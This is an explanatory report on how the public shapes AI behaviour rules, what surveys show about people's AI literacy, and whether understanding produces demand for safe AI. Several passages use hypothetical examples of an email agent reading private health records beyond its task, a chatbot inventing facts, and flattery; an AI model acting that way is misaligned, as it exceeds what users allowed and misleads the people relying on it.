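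Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people. If seven people in ten prefer one response, a score that always picks it matches 70% of their preferences, and no single score can do better. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full criteria and 76% with the core ones. On the four responses in the original study, which were quite different, the figures were only 61% and 58%.

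The test suggests that four short criteria predict the crowd's ranking about as well as fifteen untidy ones, which is useful to anyone who has to write a rule short enough to read. However, it cannot show that cutting the list was harmless. Removing a minority's criteria may barely change the combined ranking because that minority had little effect on it in the first place.

### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

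OpenAI had already used the same group's rankings to check its own rules. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), participants ranked responses without reading the *Model Spec*. A language model then read it and ranked the same responses based on its interpretation of the rules. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

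The 80% agreement may overstate how well the rules capture participants' preferences. The model that ranked the responses had already been trained on people's preferences, so its rankings may have matched the participants' for reasons unrelated to the *Model Spec*. OpenAI also calls the document "inherently underspecified", which means another model could rank the responses differently based on the same text.

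The company then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read what people had written and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want the AI to notice an indirect hint of suicide. But no researcher could read everything with many more participants.

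One change that OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* allows political content for an "unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, candidate or party. A user can therefore get a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected both because of the risks, but according to the consultancy, OpenAI postponed allowing erotica until better safeguards exist.

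The political case shows why a company might reasonably overrule its participants. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. If the model tailored its arguments to him, anyone who wanted to manipulate a man like him could pretend to be him and get the same arguments. Someone ranking four responses to a single prompt has little reason to think of that, especially since the man asked for the tailoring. OpenAI makes the same point about erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence.

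Still, OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stands in its chain of command, so the public has more say over defaults that users can switch off than over fixed limits. OpenAI lists public feedback as one of several sources of changes to the document. Dozens of employees have contributed text, any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company give the final approval.

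### Forty people and four days

Citizens' assemblies require much more of participants. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual method, in which organisers hold a lottery among volunteers to form a small group that reflects the population, and the group makes recommendations to policymakers. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such bodies a permanent part of city government. Members typically reach high levels of agreement.

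The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held one on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. The volunteers were more often university-educated than the respondents as a whole (49% against 44%) and less often on the political right (7% against 11%). The lottery corrected the imbalance in education, with 37.5% of those picked having a university education, but only slightly corrected the political one.

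Participants spent the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and choosing issues. On the second, they settled on five issues and wrote 20 proposals. Organisers edited the text live on a large screen while participants watched, and the published French wording is exactly what they approved. Participants rated the final report 10.4 out of 11 on average.

The assembly asked for a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit "good-practice criteria". It did not say what those criteria should be. Most of the proposals are about what governments and institutions should set up, and none covers how a chatbot should respond when, for example, a teenager asks it to keep a secret. This is partly because the organisers asked for proposals to political authorities and society at large. Forty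 people with two weekends to agree on every word would also struggle to write hundreds of detailed rules.

Support for such assemblies has grown during 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent British one. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, calls for a global assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help decide how fast AI should be developed. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to do so. Evaluators whom the companies bring in to apply the companies'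 own limits cannot provide that trust.

### Should the public hold the pen?

The main argument for having the public write rules for AI is legitimacy. Such rules have to trade honesty against kindness, or a teenager's privacy against a parent's wish to know. Technical expertise does not settle these trade-offs, so the people who live with the results have a claim to decide them. Few of them want technology companies to decide alone. In the EPFL AI Center's survey, 10% of respondents trusted those companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and research institutes.

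Lay people also know things that drafters do not. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI for education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean help suited to each pupil. A company that heard only "accessible" could easily build the wrong thing for one of these groups. But a survey gathers such knowledge only if it reaches people who have it. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and probably few of the people who rated the criteria on polygyny knew rural Senegal.

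The public writes vague rules, but so do experts, as OpenAI admits of its own document. Its drafters address this by adding examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses near the boundary of a rule. Lay people can judge such examples without much skill in writing, and a few hundred judgments on difficult cases may define a rule more precisely than another paragraph of principles.

Conflict between people's wishes is a more serious problem, and precise wording can make it more visible. Settings resolve some conflicts by letting one person have a chatty model and another a curt one, and OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several sets of defaults that reflect different values. But settings do not help when one person's choice affects another. If a chatbot tells a parent what a teenager said, the teenager loses privacy whatever their own settings are. One side has to lose in such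 cases, and a fair procedure can at most give that side a reason to accept the result.

Organisers can also shape the answers. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied six criteria for each, which may have influenced what people wrote, especially those who had no view before they were asked. In Switzerland, a professor from the centre that organised the assembly gave the opening lecture, and participants viewed AI more favourably by the end of the assembly. They may have changed their views because they learned something, and they rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot easily tell what a lecture left out. Running a second group with different lecturers would be a better check for bias than a satisfaction survey.

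The most worrying objection is that the surviving views are those of whoever dominates the group. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge this about their core criteria. In one of their prompts, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion requires a neutral tone with no personal opinions, while another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A response that helped a religious parent explain a traditional belief without adding that affirmation would lose a quarter of the marks. This reflects a contested moral position, though many people will think it is right. The two criteria are also hard to reconcile, although the procedure was supposed to leave only compatible ones.

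Publishing the full criteria alongside the core ones is a partial remedy, since critics can see which criteria were cut. They could not see what was left out of the comparisons used to train most reward models.

### Who does the specifying

Somebody usually rewrites what people say before a model learns a rule from it. The basic income prompt shows how much this can change the meaning. In the full list, one participant wanted arguments on both sides so that the user could reach a conclusion, while another wanted thorough information on both sides so that the response could "come to its conclusion". The core version has a single criterion, which calls for thorough pros and cons "to let the user form their own conclusion". If this criterion merges both requests, it reverses the second one. Whether a chatbot should give its own view on a political question is one of the main things such a rule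 has to specify.

OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals and accepts that its interpretation may not match their intent. The secretary has a similar problem with her agent, but she can check what it did by looking at the inbox on Monday. Governments have the same trouble with public consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI risks, and finds that much of what citizens said was lost when officials turned it into policy.

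The Swiss participants kept control of their wording, but in doing so left the details to others. If a parliament adopted their independent audit body, officials would still have to write the criteria it enforced, and so would do most of the specifying. A group that approves a general principle also authorises someone to interpret it, even if it doesn't mean to.

Lay people might have more influence by criticising drafts than by writing them. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that helps members of the public read and question laws on AI. Its users found places where a law was underspecified, which is different from stating a preference. Their requests also suggested that laws and behaviour documents both leave it unclear how their principles apply to particular cases. People with no drafting skill can find such gaps by thinking of cases the drafter forgot. A school secretary could probably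 think of several for a rule about email agents. Models and their uses keep changing, so one reading would not be enough. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help revise a model's rules continually.

Showing participants the draft would also catch many mistakes made in turning their views into rules, as long as the draft came with examples. Suppose participants say that a chatbot should keep a teenager's confidence unless there is danger, and a drafter writes "unless there is a serious risk to life". Most of them would probably approve that wording. They might change their minds on learning that it would have the chatbot keep quiet about a fifteen-year-old who has started meeting an adult stranger from the internet.

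## What the public understands about AI

People rely on some idea of what a chatbot does when they judge a rule for chatbots or write a request to one. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can and cannot do, and how to judge their output. It differs from machine fluency, and it is easy to confuse with familiarity, which is how much someone has heard about AI or used it, and with self-rated knowledge, which is how much they think they know.

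Suppose a travel agent uses a chatbot forty times a day and believes that it looks up every answer in a huge database. He always gives it the client's budget, dates and dislikes, because he would brief a colleague that way, and he gets good itineraries. He is familiar with AI and fluent at this task, but he lacks an important part of AI literacy and may be fooled the first time the chatbot invents a hotel. Now suppose an engineer who trains language models wants only the page numbers in a report corrected, but types "fix the report" and gets back a rewritten report. The engineer has plenty of AI literacy but has written a poor request.

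In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed how researchers measure such abilities and sorted them into four areas: knowing about AI and using it, checking its claims, deciding how far to rely on it, and controlling agents. Verí found no validated test that covers all of the last area, which includes limiting an agent's permissions, noticing when its plan no longer fits, and checking that its work is actually finished. The school secretary needs these skills most when her agent tidies the inbox.

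### Test scores and self-ratings

Researchers can measure AI literacy by giving people questions with right answers or by asking them to rate their own knowledge. Self-ratings cost less to collect and are more common. A 2024 review identified 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings.

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge are almost unrelated to their scores on knowledge tests. Verí combined three studies in which the same people rated their knowledge and took a test, and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone who rates their knowledge above average has about a 52% chance of scoring above average on the test. In one of those studies, scores on two different knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.58. Under the same assumption, someone who scored above average on one test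 would have about a 70% chance of scoring above average on the other.

All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. A fourth study, *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared parts of a self-rating with parts of a test among 288 teachers and found correlations from 0.07 to 0.24.

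Knowledge tests have limits too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that people who know that models make things up may still fail to catch an invention in their own work under time pressure. Some researchers therefore test people on realistic tasks. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes one such test for workers outside information technology. But knowledge does seem to matter. In a study of 83 people that Verí describes, scores on a 20-question test were a better predictor of how well people did tasks with AI than their own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT.

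### What surveys have found

Most large surveys measure familiarity or confidence. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February for *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Almost half (48%) had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. About half did not use chatbots, and nearly four in ten of those who did were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them.

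Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) also included an open question, worded online as "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind", to be answered in a few words. Chatbots came to mind first for 29% of people, robots and science fiction for 8%, and search engines for 3%. These answers show what people associate with AI, but someone who names ChatGPT may have no idea how it works.

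The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research tested knowledge of AI in a survey of 2,301 American adults in August 2025. They published the data, and Mishra (2026) analysed it in *How do people think AI works?*.

| Question | Answer counted as correct | Chose it | Most common other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Mainly play video games (5%); control robots (5%) |
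| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules (33%); people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What does AI do when someone asks it something? | It guesses which words should come next, using patterns it learned | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%); it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%) |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up | 51% | It creates images in its mind (21%); too many questions overwhelm it (18%) |

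Only 28% of people answered the third question correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing among its four answers. But 45% chose the database, so people were not guessing at random. This suggests a shared belief, or at least that the database sounded most plausible to people who had never thought about the question.

Using chatbots did not seem to correct the belief. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%), although a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A chatbot's answer looks much the same whether the model retrieved it or composed it, so people can use a chatbot for years without seeing anything that contradicts the belief.

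Some people make the opposite mistake and treat the machine too much like a person. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a survey of 353 American adults in September 2025, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions. Experience may help more here. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research in which experienced users treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting on its own and became uneasy. Someone who thinks the machine has made an error can at least try rephrasing the request.

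### When chatbots do look things up

The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, because a current chatbot may search the web before answering a question about, say, tomorrow's train times. Search engines have also added AI-written summaries to their results, and 65% of American adults told Pew Research Center in August 2025 that they see these at least sometimes. Someone who has seen a chatbot list its sources has some reason to say that it looks things up.

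The official answer is still correct about the language model, which composes its reply word by word even after a search and can misreport a page it has just read. But it is incomplete about the product people use. In its experiment's comprehension check, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) marked "By using search engines" as a wrong answer to how language models generate text, though a chatbot user could reasonably have picked it. The word "guessing" may also suggest that answers are usually unreliable.

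Asking people what AI systems might do would test their understanding better than asking how the systems work. Questions could include whether a chatbot can cite a court case that never happened, whether it might give two people different answers to the same question, and whether an AI agent will stay out of a private folder that nobody has mentioned. A travel agent who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might still get all of these right, and he would then know most of what he needs.

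### From a belief to a request

People who believe in the database could plausibly write poor requests, because leaving things out would make sense if the belief were true. Suppose the secretary wants to write to a family whose child has missed three weeks of school because of an operation.

| If the chatbot looked answers up | She could reasonably | With a language model, the risk is |
|---|---|---|
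| Keywords would find the right entry | Type "absence letter school" | A stern letter about truancy |
| The entry would be the same whatever her reason for asking | Leave out that the child is recovering | A letter with the wrong purpose |
| Looking something up would change nothing | Set no limits | An agent that sends the letter before she has read it |
| Somebody would have checked the entry | Trust the result | An invented rule about attendance |

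Researchers have tested only parts of this chain, and the best evidence concerns habits. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) had 450 people each use ChatGPT for one of six decision-making tasks, on subjects such as diet and public safety. Participants with a lot of search engine experience wrote structured, less conversational prompts and changed them little. Those who often used virtual assistants wrote prompts that sounded like commands. When ChatGPT fell short of their expectations, participants wrote more detailed prompts, so the habits were not fixed.

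A person can type keywords out of habit while knowing that a chatbot is not a search engine. Some of the beginning programmers in the study by Nguyen and colleagues believed that keywords mattered, but their interviews did not show that this belief caused their failures. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) compared users' expectations of a chatbot, including that they would use it "like a search engine", with how their conversations went. Expectations mattered most when the chatbot did not behave as users had expected.

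Researchers cannot tell from a short prompt what its writer believes about AI. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users had learned how much the system can infer. Someone who pastes in a letter without comment may therefore understand current models quite well, while someone who types three keywords may not, even though both prompts leave out much the same things.

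The link between belief and trust is also mostly untested. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that some scientists had wrong ideas about how models generate code, and called for research on whether these misunderstandings affect how people check the code. Researchers could test the whole chain directly by correcting the database belief in a random half of a group, then counting how often people in each half stated a purpose or a constraint and how often they checked the answer.

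### Who is keen to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that between 64% and 74% of people in four polls predicted this. Their seven studies mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more.

The researchers measured receptivity, meaning willingness to use AI, in several ways. In a comparison of 27 countries, people in countries with less AI talent were more positive about AI products. Among 234 American undergraduates, those who scored lower on a 25-question test were more willing to have a chatbot help with written assignments. A representative sample of 1,006 people in the United States said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as coming up with a funny story or suggesting what to do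 on a date. For every ten additional questions that participants answered correctly, their preference was about one point closer to the human on a seven-point scale.

Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a joke without having a sense of humour are more likely to find AI awe-inspiring, and so more willing to use it. The data fit this explanation, since people with lower scores did find AI more magical. They also rated it as less capable and feared it more, so expecting better results does not explain their greater willingness to use it. But nobody randomly assigned people to know more or less about AI, so some other difference between them could explain the link.

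In the seventh study, people who knew less about AI were again more willing to use it, but only for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities. For other tasks, people who knew more were more willing. Those who understand AI least may therefore be the most willing to give it work that depends on taste or feeling, where it is especially hard to say what one wants.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the third study, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. The overall link between higher literacy and less use held up, but it came mainly from image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools. As literacy scores went from very low to very high, the predicted chance of never having used such a tool rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose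 only from 27% to 35%, and whether that link was statistically significant depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random gets a low test score and also appears to use several tools that most people don't. The original study included attention checks and still found the link after controlling for general knowledge, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. The reanalysis used the same data, so it cannot replace a replication with new participants.

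### Literacy and overconfidence

People can overestimate how well they perform when using AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT on each one. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Most participants described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer.

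Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more, although they did no better on the problems. The correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the differences between people. More importantly, participants rated their own AI literacy. People who think highly of their abilities will tend to rate themselves highly at both understanding AI and solving logic problems, even if real knowledge of AI has no effect on their judgment. Tully and colleagues measured literacy with tests, so the two results can't be combined to conclude that knowledgeable people are more reluctant to use AI but more overconfident when they do.

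A second study by Fernandes and colleagues makes it doubtful that AI caused the overconfidence. It offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. People with ChatGPT thought they had got 17.1 right but had got 13.3, while people without it thought they had got 13.6 but had got 9.7. AI raised people's scores but did not make them better at estimating those scores, since both groups were too high by nearly four points. Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes further than this comparison supports.

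### Teaching people about AI

Explaining how a system works can backfire. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use one, and the other half watched a video that also explained how it works. Everyone then wrote a job application letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate mistakes in spelling or grammar.

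The researchers expected the explanation to help people catch the mistakes. Those who received it understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much. The study was small, and its eight-person pilot had the opposite result. In the pilot, flawed text made up 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who got the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others.

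Teaching people to question a model's output may work better than teaching them how models work. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Their ratings of their own knowledge and confidence hardly changed and did not predict their behaviour or performance. The forty-minute lesson by Ma and colleagues also changed behaviour without explaining how models work.

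In its original form, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. A duty like this would apply to the secretary's school, but it would not cover the parents who use chatbots at home to write to her. The school would also decide what counts as sufficient. If the head teacher checked by asking staff how much they had learned from a course, she would learn very little about whether any of them would now stop an agent from opening the health records.

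## Whether understanding leads to demand for safe systems

One argument for teaching the public about AI is that it would make AI systems safer. People who understood AI would worry about its risks and make requests specific enough to act on. They would buy safer systems and vote for politicians who require safety, and developers and legislators would respond to win those sales and votes. The school secretary, for example, would then get an agent that does not access health records by default.

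The argument depends on all of these steps. But people could also demand safe AI without understanding it, and to some extent they already do.

### Concern without much understanding

Most evidence on concern comes from the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited adults. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but wording made a large difference to the results. In a Pew survey in June, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took a middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The surveys differed in other ways too, but a middle answer seems to attract mostly people with mildly favourable views, so quoting only the 9% makes the public look more hostile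 to AI than it is.

Concern about AI has grown in Pew's surveys, where the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now, although the 2021 question introduced AI in slightly different words. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's latest survey, from October, more people worried that AI was moving too fast, and negative views of its effects on schools and the environment had risen sharply. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view and 8% think AI is developing too slowly.

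It is harder to tell which risks people have in mind. In September, 73% of people polled by Quinnipiac were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac named the danger and asked only how much it worried them, though Roser takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people asked in 2024 to rate several dangers thought catastrophes much less likely than harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

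Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, which suggests that learning about AI doesn't simply make people more worried. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of experts expect AI to improve medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the American public. For schools, the figures are 61% and 24%. But people who chose to work on AI may have been optimistic about it from the start, and someone who expects AI to greatly improve medicine can still want it strictly tested.

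Knowledge of AI seems to go with support for regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to say it needs regulation, as were older, richer and more educated people. This fits Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less are keener to use AI. Neither study shows that teaching someone about AI would change their mind. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 German survey, suggests that seeking information makes people aware of regulation, while their support for it depends more on their politics and on whether they think current policy is adequate.

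People don't need to understand AI to want politicians to act on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Only 24% knew that language models work by prediction, less than the third expected from guessing among the three answers. Yet 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, often because they feared job losses.

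### From a worry to a request

"Intervene" gives a legislator little guidance. Labow's survey is only slightly more specific. Eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of both parties called this important, and the same was true of promoting innovation. Respondents could call everything important without saying what they would give up, as when a user lists requirements without ranking them.

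Polls that force a choice reveal more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results, in percent.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66 | 21 |
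| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63 | 17 |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62 | 24 |

The exact figures deserve less trust than the general pattern. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), participants came from opt-in web panels, which anyone can join. Roser left such polls out because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample. The wording also favored the standards option, which mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while the "no regulation" option left all responsibility with users. The result is therefore also some evidence about liability, since only 8% chose the option that made users alone responsible for harm.

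The institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support for a particular measure, banning a local data centre, was less stable. It fell from 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

Many people may support a pause on AI development mainly because they doubt that anyone will check the systems otherwise. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems to mandatory standards, although a ban is a different proposal from a pause.

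Lundgren and Tallberg avoided loaded alternatives by showing people pairs of imaginary regulations. These varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose safety-first regulations about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. That is much narrower than 78 to 8, mainly because both options were regulations, so much of the 78% is probably a rejection of having no rules at all. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

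People also say they would give something up for safer AI. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, most chose rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead.

People make their most definite requests about situations they know. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans would let AI do many medical and administrative tasks as long as a person reviews the work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. A hospital could act on these preferences, although it would still have to give the reviewer enough time to catch mistakes.

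Some popular requests are less definite than they sound. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A law could meet that request literally by requiring a button that closes the chat window while the agent keeps working. Voters would need to know something about agents to notice the problem.

### What warnings change

Several experiments have tested how people respond to information about AI's dangers. Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three studies. Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without consistently reducing their concern about immediate harms. The researchers also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but their main article reports only perceptions of AI's risks and benefits.

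Longer texts can have larger effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that articles about severe risks substantially changed people's views of AI, while describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. They measured views immediately after people read the articles.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of the 15 who had heard little about the argument before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This suggests that people new to the argument are the easiest to persuade. However, the survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and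 some people may have given the answer they thought Soares wanted, since he was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

Battiston and colleagues provide the best evidence on demand for policy. They randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and jobs, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. About two months later, a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants found no remaining difference between the groups.

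The pessimistic statement also did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two made them slightly less willing. Across the whole study, about 43% said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% went to the website and did it. It is therefore hard to tell from the share of people who say they support a measure how many would make an effort for it. Still, Battiston and colleagues estimate that the same 3% rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States.

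These experiments tested the effects of warnings and arguments more than the effects of understanding. A person can read a frightening article without learning how a tested system differs from an untested one, and someone who concludes that nothing can make AI safe has little reason to demand tests. A more relevant experiment would explain to people how evaluators test AI systems, then ask them to choose between a strong bill and a weak bill that both promise safety. If the explanation helped them pick the strong one, it would have improved what they ask for as well as how strongly they ask for it.

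### When buyers cannot see safety

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the used-car market to describe what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars may refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and the price buyers will pay.

The same reasoning suggests that warnings could make AI less safe. Suppose a careful developer spends $30 a month to provide an email agent that reliably stays out of private folders, and a careless developer spends $10 to provide one that does not. Buyers would pay $40 for the safe agent and $24 for the careless one if they could tell them apart. They can't, but they know that half the agents on sale are safe, so they will pay up to $32 for either, which is enough to cover the careful developer's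 costs.

Now a public campaign teaches buyers how much damage a careless agent can do, so they will pay at most $14 for one. They will pay at most $27 for an agent that might be either kind. The careful developer can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market, while the careless one still makes a profit at $14. Buyers understand the risk better but are left with only unsafe agents, because they have not learned which agents are safe. If buyers had a label they could trust, the careful developer could charge up to $40 both before and after the campaign.

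Real markets for AI are less bleak, because a few well-known companies dominate them and have reputations to lose. Akerlof mentioned brand names and guarantees as remedies. Reputation works well for faults that users notice. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 51% of the American language model users surveyed said they had abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly or gave inaccurate answers. Reputation works less well for faults that users don't notice, such as an agent reading the health records while it tidies an inbox, or for faults they often like, such as flattery.

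Even a buyer with perfect information might pay too little for safety. The secretary's school bears the cost of a safer agent, while much of the benefit goes to the pupils' families. A label would help the school choose an agent, but the school would still have less reason than the families to care about safety.

Developers also see people's use of AI more clearly than their fears about it. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes the same mix of worry and regular use. People can use AI regularly and still worry about it, just as a person can drive every day and want speed limits. But a company that judged demand from its usage figures would see little reason to change.

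A safety label would have to be quite specific. An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its model, so a label for the model alone could mislead someone who buys an agent. The label would also need to name the version tested, and people would have to draw the right conclusion from it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated content made people think it less accurate but had limited broader effects. Those labels only identify where a text came from, which is easier to establish than whether an agent is safe.

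People's preferences between rules also don't show what they would pay for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg gave no price for any of the regulations they showed people. Someone who prefers a safety-first law might still choose the $14 agent over the $40 one, especially if the likely victims are strangers.

### The 2026 midterms

If two candidates both promise safe AI, few voters could tell whose bill would do more, just as buyers have difficulty telling which product is safer. In Labow's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

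The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether concern would influence votes anyway. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion because a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts that majority at 56% in NBC's exit poll, counting people who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

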